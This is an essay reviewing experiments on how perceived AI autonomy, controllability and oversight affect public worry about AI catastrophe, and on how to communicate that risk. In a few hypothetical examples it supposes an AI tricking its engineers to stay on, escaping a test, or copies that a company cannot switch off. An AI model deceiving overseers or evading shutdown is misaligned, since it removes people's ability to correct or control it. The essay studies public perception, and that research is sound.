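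In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time, while the non-autonomous version never could. In one example, the autonomous version turned itself on when a cool breeze blew in, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient version felt nothing.

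Participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with three statements about AI being harmful, for example to future generations. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. The autonomy figures for the last two experiments are rough conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | What varied | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
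|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | Sentience | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | Both | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | Both, without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant |

Making an AI seem more autonomous increased perceived harm every time, but not by much. The three estimates, weighted by sample size, average about 0.16 standard deviations. The apparent decline from 0.28 to 0.11 could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, but people's ratings of how harmful AI is in general rose by only about half a point on the seven-point scale.

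Pauketat and colleagues report much larger pooled effects, of 0.72 for autonomy and 0.92 for sentience. These are averages over seven outcomes, including how autonomous and sentient Corion itself seemed and how well people thought AIs should be treated. They show that the descriptions greatly changed how people saw AI, but they aren't estimates of the effect on worry.

Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the descriptions didn't specify whether it was autonomous. People in that experiment also rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the non-sentient one. When the descriptions covered both characteristics, sentience had no significant effect on perceived harm. People may therefore have feared an AI with feelings mainly because they assumed it would also act on its own.

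Autonomy had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI, but worry may still influence policy views. People who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If autonomy raises perceived harm by 0.16 standard deviations and the correlation is about 0.5, support for bans should rise by only about 0.08 standard deviations, which these experiments could easily have missed.

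The choice of policies may also matter. The questions covered bans on sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, neither of which is much like an assistant that sets its own goals. Złotowski and colleagues did find more opposition, perhaps because they asked about robotics research after showing people robots. Their robots could also disregard commands, whereas Corion, in the example, went no further than reading about the weather. People might still be able to stop an AI that can start itself.

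### When mistakes are serious

People have little reason to care who controls a machine if they expect it to do little damage. In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues varied how automated an AI was and how serious its mistakes would be. In late 2023, they surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf countries about scenarios involving cleaning robots and smart cars. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how concerned they were about each AI's potential risks.

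| Scenario | UK, low automation | UK, high automation | Gulf, low automation | Gulf, high automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | 2.60 | 2.63 | 3.42 | 3.35 |
| Serious consequences | 4.44 | 5.16 | 4.06 | 4.26 |

Automation had almost no effect on concern when the consequences were minor. When they were serious, automation raised concern by about 0.6 standard deviations in the UK and about 0.14 in the Gulf. The seriousness of the consequences had a larger effect than automation in both samples.

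This fits the idea that people consider control when they judge danger. An unsupervised car might kill someone, whereas an unsupervised cleaning robot might only miss a patch of floor. If lack of control were frightening in itself, the unsupervised cleaning robot should have caused at least slightly more concern than the supervised one. But automation may hardly affect owners' sense of control over a cleaning robot, since anyone can pick it up and put it in a cupboard.

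The results don't fit very well with the idea that risk ratings mostly reflect a general like or dislike of the technology. When the stakes were low, British participants expected more positive changes from the more automated AI than from the less automated one (4.66 against 4.17), yet they were no less concerned about its risks. When the stakes were high, they expected fewer positive changes from the more automated AI (3.20 against 3.68), so general dislike could explain part of their extra concern about it.

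The low-stakes scenarios seem to have been about the cleaning robot and the high-stakes ones about the car, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the stakes and how much to the product. The comparison between countries is also uncertain, because the British sample was older and had a higher proportion of women, and people in different cultures may use rating scales differently.

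### Threats to jobs and personal control

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports an experiment with 314 people in which stories stressing AI's control over humans increased anxiety about AI replacing workers. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for people's general confidence in themselves and their abilities.

The effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. Workers who find AI useful may look forward to its help, but an AI that is good at their tasks could also more plausibly replace them. In a separate survey of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as having more control over humans were more anxious about their jobs, and the strength of this link again depended on how useful they thought AI was.

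The experiment shows that stories about control can cause worry, but not that people disliked the loss of control itself. An AI that could control people could presumably also do many of their jobs, so readers could have become more anxious simply because the stories made AI seem more powerful. The risk of losing a job is also very different from the risk of human extinction, which doesn't depend on a person's skills or employer.

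Danger can also reduce people's sense of control. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,128 people in China. In the first, as described in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026), 270 participants read either an article about robots replacing human labour or one that dismissed robots as a fad. People who read about job losses felt less control over their lives and preferred stricter social hierarchies, in which everyone has a clearly defined rank. When surveys link low control with high worry, the worry may therefore be reducing the sense of control, rather than the reverse.

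The second experiment tested whether restoring people's sense of control would remove the effect on their preference for hierarchy. Its 400 participants each read one of the same two articles. Half then wrote about a time when they had felt a lot of control, and the others wrote about an everyday routine. The article about job losses increased the preference for hierarchy among people who wrote about a routine, but not among those who wrote about being in control. Xu and colleagues explain this with compensatory control, the idea from the research on trust that people who lack control look for order elsewhere.

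The writing task is useful because it can change a person's sense of control without changing the danger. People who remember organising a wedding, for example, learn nothing new about what robots can do. If the task also made them less afraid of robots, that would be good evidence that lack of control itself causes fear. But the experiment mainly measured preference for hierarchy, which could fall without any change in fear of robots. Remembering a success might also affect the results by improving people's mood. To test this, a third group could write about a happy event they did not control, such as a surprise party.

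### Changing the oversight instead of the AI

No published experiment appears to have varied shutdown, oversight or regulation and then measured fear of an AI catastrophe. The third experiment by Xu and colleagues came fairly close. Its 458 participants watched videos of robots that either easily performed tasks such as opening doors or struggled with them. They then read an essay describing either an orderly society with laws able to handle AI or a disorderly one that was unprepared for it. Watching the capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who read about the disorderly society.

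This suggests that belief in institutional control can change how people respond to powerful machines. But the essays also described how orderly society was in general, so the AI laws may not have caused the effect. And as in the second experiment, people can want more hierarchy without being afraid.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, varied specific limits on human control. Their preregistered experiment included 1,198 people in the UK, each of whom read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and decisions on bail. In some scenarios officials did all the work, and in others AI helped them and brought clear benefits. Some of the AI scenarios also included a warning about one of three problems:

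- the government might become so dependent on AI that it could not go back
- people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions
- nobody might be able to see how the AI reached them

After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions and that "anonymous forces" made decisions affecting their lives. The average was 4.14 when officials did the work. Each of the three warnings raised it to about 5.4, an increase of almost 0.9 standard deviations. The warnings also reduced trust in the government, and about two-thirds of the people who read them wanted the state to use less AI.

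The favourable description of AI raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71 but, surprisingly, lowered people's sense of control by 0.36 points. So a sense of control is not the same as trust, since the two can move in opposite directions.

Wuttke and colleagues also show that a short text can greatly change people's sense of control, at least for a few minutes. But some of the change may have come from participants repeating what they had just read. Someone who reads that the government can't take decisions back from AI will probably agree that the country is losing control. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants became more afraid, because it measured trust, control and support for AI.

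Telling people that a safeguard is missing may affect them more than telling them that one exists. A survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working for a company whose largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel things. Some learned that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, some learned that it had none, and others learned nothing about safeguards. Average support for the project, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.54 with safeguards, 0.52 with no information, and −0.60 without safeguards.

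The researchers seem to have assumed there would be safeguards unless they learned otherwise. The public might similarly assume that a company can turn off its own AI. If so, hearing that it can would reassure hardly anyone, while hearing that it can't could alarm people. However, these safeguards protected the AI from suffering rather than people from the AI, and support for a project is not a measure of fear.

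Experiments on regulation can miss its effect on worry if they measure worry only before the experimental part begins. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of preferences about AI rules in which participants answered questions about how risky and unpredictable AI was before the experimental part. Their answers can help explain which rules people prefer, but can't show whether rules make AI less worrying.

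### What else changes with autonomy

The main weakness of the autonomy experiments is that a more autonomous AI may also seem more capable, more humanlike and more novel. Any of these could increase worry even if people didn't care about control.

Capability is the most serious problem because it can have a larger effect than autonomy did. In a pilot study from *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 people in the UK read either that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than humans or that it could not match them in the near future. The average danger rating was 5.08 out of 7 in the first group and 4.05 in the second. That is a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, compared with about 0.16 for autonomy's effect on perceived harm. If the autonomous Corion seemed even moderately more capable than the other version, that could explain autonomy's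 entire effect.

But the texts about intelligence may have changed beliefs about control too. Someone who reads that AI will soon surpass humans at everything has reason to doubt that humans will stay in charge. The experiment therefore can't show how dangerous people would find a very intelligent AI that they were sure they could stop.

Greater intelligence doesn't always make an AI seem more dangerous. In another pilot study, 374 people read about OmegaAI, a fictional system for developing vaccines. Participants who read that experts were impressed by it rated it slightly less dangerous than those who read that it was no better than existing AI (4.07 versus 4.39), though the evidence for this difference was weak. The first group also trusted it much more and expected it to be more moral. The description gave readers a benefit to think about, since the AI may have found a vaccine in minutes,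 and didn't suggest that it might replace them.

A robot's humanlike appearance can change how people react to its abilities. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans one of four videos about a new generation of robots. Some saw an interview with an android that had skin, hair and clothes, and others saw an obviously mechanical robot. Each video also said either that the robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess or only that they could do these tasks.

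| Robot | Threat to jobs, resources and safety when it can do the tasks | Threat when it outperforms humans |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike android | 4.33 | 4.88 |
| Obvious machine | 4.49 | 4.25 |

Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that superior ability made an android seem more threatening but had no significant effect for a robot that was obviously a machine. They suggest that people may assume a capable robot is under human control if it looks like a machine. Perceived control would then be part of the explanation, but they didn't measure it. Films about murderous androids could also explain the result.

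Humanlike wording has less effect than a humanlike body. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the systems "think" and make decisions, while others described them in mechanical terms. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference in concern about losing control, including concern that humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. So a few humanlike verbs probably don't explain the Corion results.

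A humanlike mind is a more plausible explanation, because the autonomous Corion seemed to have much more of a mind than the other version, by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first experiment. But describing Corion as sentient increased the impression of a mind even more, and it didn't significantly increase perceived harm when the descriptions also specified autonomy. If people feared AI minds in general, sentience should have had the larger effect. They could still fear a mind that makes plans, since sentience mainly concerns feelings.

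Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most people have used software that waits for instructions, but far fewer have used an assistant that stops its work to study the weather. In the psychometric surveys, a hazard's novelty helped make it seem unknown. Yogeeswaran and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling every participant that the robots were a new generation, but an android might still seem newer than a robot that looks like a toy.

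### Crossing capability with controllability

A better experiment would vary capability and controllability separately. Each participant would read about one fictional AI, with its level of each assigned at random. In every version, the AI would have no face or feelings, work unsupervised for the same number of hours a day, offer the same benefits, come from the same company, and be equally new.

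The experiment would vary the AI's capability and the company's control over it. The AI would either do office work about as well as a trainee or outperform leading experts in every field. The company would either be able to switch off every copy at once or be unable to reach copies on customers' computers. A copy on a customer's computer can be out of reach without being clever, whereas an AI that stayed on by tricking its engineers would seem more capable as well as less controllable.

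Participants would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say how afraid they were. They would also rate how capable, humanlike and novel the AI seemed. If the unreachable AI scored higher on any of these, its description would have affected something besides controllability, and the researchers would need to rewrite it.

Suppose people think the trainee-level AI has a 0.1% chance of starting a disaster and the expert-level AI has a 10% chance. Suppose they also expect attempts to stop a disaster to fail 5% of the time if the company can reach every copy of the AI and 50% of the time if it can't. The two-part formula for catastrophe multiplies these two chances to predict how likely people would think a catastrophe is in each version.

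| | Company can reach every copy | Company can't reach every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee-level AI | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Expert-level AI | 0.5% | 5% |

Losing control adds 4.5 percentage points to the danger from the expert-level AI and less than 0.05 points to the danger from the trainee-level AI, but it multiplies both by ten. The researchers would have to decide in advance whether to compare percentage points or ratios, because the same answers could show that control matters much more for the more capable AI if they compare points, or equally for both if they compare ratios.

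These four versions can't fully separate the view that lack of control itself causes worry from the view that people take control into account when they judge the danger, because under both views, people would worry more about an AI that nobody can stop. Another comparison could vary control but keep the stated danger the same. For example, some participants could read about an AI with a 10% chance of starting a disaster, which people would fail to stop 1% of the time. Others could read about an AI with a 0.2% chance of starting one, which people would fail to stop half the time. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in both cases, but people have much more control over the first AI.

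This comparison could miss any extra fear of the less controllable AI, because a 10% chance of an AI starting a disaster may sound frightening even if people would almost always stop it. Some participants might also reject the figures, so the researchers should ask participants for their own estimates too. The writing task from the hierarchy experiments provides a separate test, because it changes people's sense of personal control without describing AI.

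| Comparison | If lack of control itself causes worry | If control stands in for other concerns | If control is part of judging danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee-level AI, unreachable or reachable | More worry about the unreachable AI | Little difference, because trust and benefits are the same | Very slightly more worry about the unreachable AI |
| Expert-level AI, unreachable or reachable | More worry about the unreachable AI | Little difference, for the same reason | Much more worry about the unreachable AI |
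| Same stated danger, less or more control | More worry about the less controllable AI | Little difference | Little difference, if people accept the figures |
| Remembering control or a happy event | Less fear after remembering control | Little difference | Little difference |

If control stands in for other concerns, controllability should also have a larger effect on worry when researchers leave out the information about the company and the benefits. Participants would then have to guess, and might assume that a company that can't reach its own software is careless.

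The experiment would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if controllability changes worry by 0.16 standard deviations, the size of autonomy's effect on perceived harm. It would need about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between controllability's effects for the trainee-level and expert-level AIs.

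## What this means for communicating catastrophic risk

Governments, companies and campaigners can't wait for better experiments before talking to the public about catastrophic risk. People who hear that someone can control a danger may relax and stop asking for the safeguards that would control it, but they may give up if they hear that nobody can.

Some evidence suggests that people are resigned to AI. In Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, participants often said they felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. But the study had only 13 participants and no comparison group, so we can't tell whether feeling powerless made them accept the risks. Some may have called themselves powerless to excuse doing nothing.

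### Acting on the danger or managing the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of this problem in 1992, the extended parallel process model. Suppose engineers warn the residents of a valley that the dam above them may fail. According to the model, each resident responds in steps:

1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad a flood would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the warning.
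2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy. This includes whether the recommended action works ("response efficacy") and whether they can carry it out ("self-efficacy").
3. If efficacy seems high, they try to control the danger, for example by moving to higher ground. If it seems low, they try to control their fear instead.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists ways people control their fear, including avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat.

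Under the model, communicators may be able to solve their problem by saying that people could control a danger without implying that they already do. For example, "Regulators could require companies to prove they can shut down their AI systems" gives listeners something to demand, while saying that regulators already make sure of this tells them they can stop worrying.

### What the meta-analyses found

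Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on fear appeals, messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they don't follow the advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation, compared with a less frightening message or none. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received a fear appeal would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

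Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. Appeals without one still helped, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated self-efficacy from response efficacy. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.31. The table shows how the effect varied with what the message told people.

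| Statement in the message | Whether the action works | Whether people can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| None | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Negative | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled the effect, but adding that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. Only one study in the collection varied the two statements independently, so the second result comes mainly from comparing different studies.

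The bottom row is the closest these studies come to testing whether hopeless messages make people give up. Even messages that called the action ineffective had a positive average effect, and the effect of messages that called it difficult was too small to distinguish from zero. But these averages come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, respectively. The messages were also fairly mild compared with telling people that nobody can stop a superintelligent AI. One told women that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer.

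In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals produced the most defensive responses when efficacy was low, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later results of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who measured persuasion rather than defensiveness. A smoker might avoid thinking about a frightening advertisement and still become slightly more willing to quit.

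Making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average difference of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, across 21 comparisons of very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones.

There is much less evidence about what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

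### When one person can't remove the danger

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people can often protect themselves. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else is vaccinated, but signing a petition about AI makes someone safer only if enough other people sign, politicians respond, and the resulting law works. Each of these conditions is another reason to doubt that acting is worthwhile.

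Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of human extinction from 4% to 2%, and a campaign by a million people would raise the chance of a treaty from 10% to 30%. The campaign would reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points (0.2 × 2). Each campaigner's average share of the reduction is four in a billion, which is almost no reason to join for someone who cares only about their own survival. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the same share amounts to saving 32 lives on average. Campaigners can therefore truthfully tell people that their help matters, but the argument is much stronger as an appeal to concern for others than to self-protection.

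The closest evidence in the meta-analyses comes from messages about the environment or society. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for these messages, close to their overall average. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. One possible reason for the difference is that Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes, and it is easier to agree that pollution is dangerous than to act on it. Both estimates come from only about a dozen comparisons, and the two analyses share many of the same studies.

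Another result suggests that sustained campaigns may be harder to inspire than single acts. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated ones, such as exercising. Getting a treaty passed and enforced would take years of work, unlike signing a petition.

Health research also provides little evidence about belief in a group's power to act. Antinuclear activists in the 1980s had that belief but felt no safer, which suggests a communicator can encourage action without removing worry.

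### What happens when people hear that AI could kill everyone

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none.

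In the two experiments that asked how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe, the existential headlines raised ratings by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence that they distracted people from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of 10. This difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear again in the third and largest experiment.

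Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention. It also doesn't show how beliefs about control affect people's worries, because the study varied the type of risk or benefit, but not whether anyone could control AI or what readers could do about it.

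Talk of extinction may still be a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18 covering six themes, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

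Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, think people avoid messages that remind them of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same theory about fear appeals that mention death, and found no support for them. In the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, even though weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death.

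A simpler explanation is that people think job losses are more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. In Witte's model, people who see little threat ignore a warning before they consider whether they can do anything about it, so they need evidence that the danger is real more than they need hope.

The message test didn't vary or measure beliefs about control or efficacy, and it didn't measure whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who believes retraining will solve the problem has high efficacy in Witte's sense, but no reason to ask for a law. Campaigners therefore need to consider which action people feel able to take.

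Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms could still reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which could later cover more dangerous systems. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, in which case a campaign could achieve its goals but do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

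### The Harvard audience

A longer presentation can change people's estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After about an hour of talk, moderated discussion and audience questions, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

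The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The event had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Among these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues includes a similar pattern from the 1970s. Warnings about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66), but warnings about marijuana had a slightly negative effect on people who used it (−0.17). People probably change their minds more easily about a danger they have no settled opinion on.

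The Harvard study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. Some people in the self-selected audience may have given higher answers because they thought the organisers expected them to. The study didn't vary or measure beliefs about control or efficacy, so it can't show whether the audience left more willing to act or more inclined to give up.

### The case for reassurance

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue that existential fears about AI come largely from poor education about it and from media coverage that dwells on harm. To reduce these fears, they recommend that companies explain and monitor their systems, that governments pass and enforce AI laws, and that the public learn more about what AI can and can't do.

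Most of these steps could make AI safer as well as less frightening, which is the best argument for this approach. If a regulator inspects a system and finds that its shutdown procedure works, people have good reason to worry less. Unnecessary fear is also harmful, since it can keep people away from useful technology and make them miserable.

Hilliard and colleagues call the threat of an AI takeover low, partly because of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. But even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so these forecasts are a poor reason not to worry. Education may not reassure people either. In Field's survey, the AI experts who knew more about supervising advanced AI were less confident that an off switch would work, though his short reading experiment found no clear effect.

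False reassurance can also work. The panic patients who had a dial that did nothing felt better, and no harm came of it. But if a useless safeguard makes the public feel better about AI, politicians lose a reason to demand one that works.

False reassurance can destroy trust too, and companies that admit some risk stand to lose less of it when something goes wrong. Suppose a company says its AI has a one in 1,000 chance per year of escaping a test, while critics say one in ten. If the AI escapes in the first year, an observer who had thought both figures equally plausible should now consider the critics' figure 100 times as likely as the company's. If the company had admitted to a one in 20 chance, the observer should consider the critics' figure only twice as likely.

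### The case for stating the danger in full

Others think the public should hear the worst that experts fear, along with a remedy. One argument is that people can't judge a policy properly if they don't know what it is supposed to prevent. A voter who thinks AI regulation is only about chatbots and jobs may see no point in an expensive treaty on superintelligence.

For example, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China.

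This follows the advice from fear appeal research to pair a threat with an action that works. But readers have to believe in the remedy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who accepts both Lifland's account of the danger and Amodei's view of a pause would be very frightened and without hope, which in Witte's model leads to avoidance or denial.

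Communicators shouldn't exaggerate how well a remedy works to avoid this. If a treaty would only halve the risk, saying so is more honest than promising safety and still gives people a reason to support the treaty.

Warnings can also damage trust. If experts give a 10% chance of disaster and nothing happens, many people will remember the forecast as a false alarm, even if it was reasonable. Scientists may regret speaking out, as recombinant DNA researchers reportedly did, but staying silent can damage trust in them more if the danger turns out to be real.

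### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about control

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on choices by developers and governments, including how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

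OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

Both statements present the danger as controllable but not yet fully controlled. They describe actions that might work, so they offer what Witte calls response efficacy. They offer ordinary readers much less self-efficacy, because only companies and governments can delay training or set limits. Voters can at least support the legislation Amodei proposes.

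Anthropic's six-week delay in training could also reassure people much more than it should, if Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years. But a delay that costs a company money is better evidence of good intentions than a promise.

Early reactions to Amodei's essay from people who follow AI closely were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave Anthropic credit for other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from improving AI's abilities to safety work.

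None of this shows how the wider public received the statements. Two months earlier, most Americans had little or no trust in the people running AI companies, so many may have discounted what they heard. A good test would randomly assign people to read Amodei's argument, the same argument from an independent scientist, or an unrelated text. It would then measure their fear, their estimates of the danger, and whether they contacted a politician. A poll taken after the announcement couldn't separate the announcement's effect from that of other news.

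### Advice for communicators

Communicators should decide whether to reduce worry, make beliefs more accurate or encourage action, because a message that achieves one of these can undermine another. The table lists the best-supported advice first.

| Advice | Main goal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a specific action and explain why it would work | Action | Strong for health intentions, weak for collective action |
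| Don't avoid extinction risk just to keep attention on present harms | Accurate belief | Fairly strong for individuals, untested for institutions |
| Once people understand the danger, don't add more frightening detail | Action | Moderate, mostly from health |
| Lead with jobs or children to get attention | Action | Weak, because the test measured only which messages people found compelling |
| Say how much a safeguard reduces the risk and how much risk remains | Accurate belief | Weak, because it rests mainly on reasoning about trust |
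| Give people a real say in decisions | Less worry | Weak, and untested for AI catastrophe |

Reducing worry is a reasonable goal when people overestimate a danger or when fear is ruining their lives without helping anyone, but a bad one when the danger is real and public pressure might reduce it. Either way, communicators can help people judge for themselves by saying specifically what can and can't be controlled. An AI company could say that it can switch off every copy of a model on its own computers within ten minutes, that outside inspectors test this every month, and that it has no way to switch off a stolen copy. That would give people some reassurance, an accurate idea of the remaining danger, and a reason to ask what the company is doing to prevent theft.
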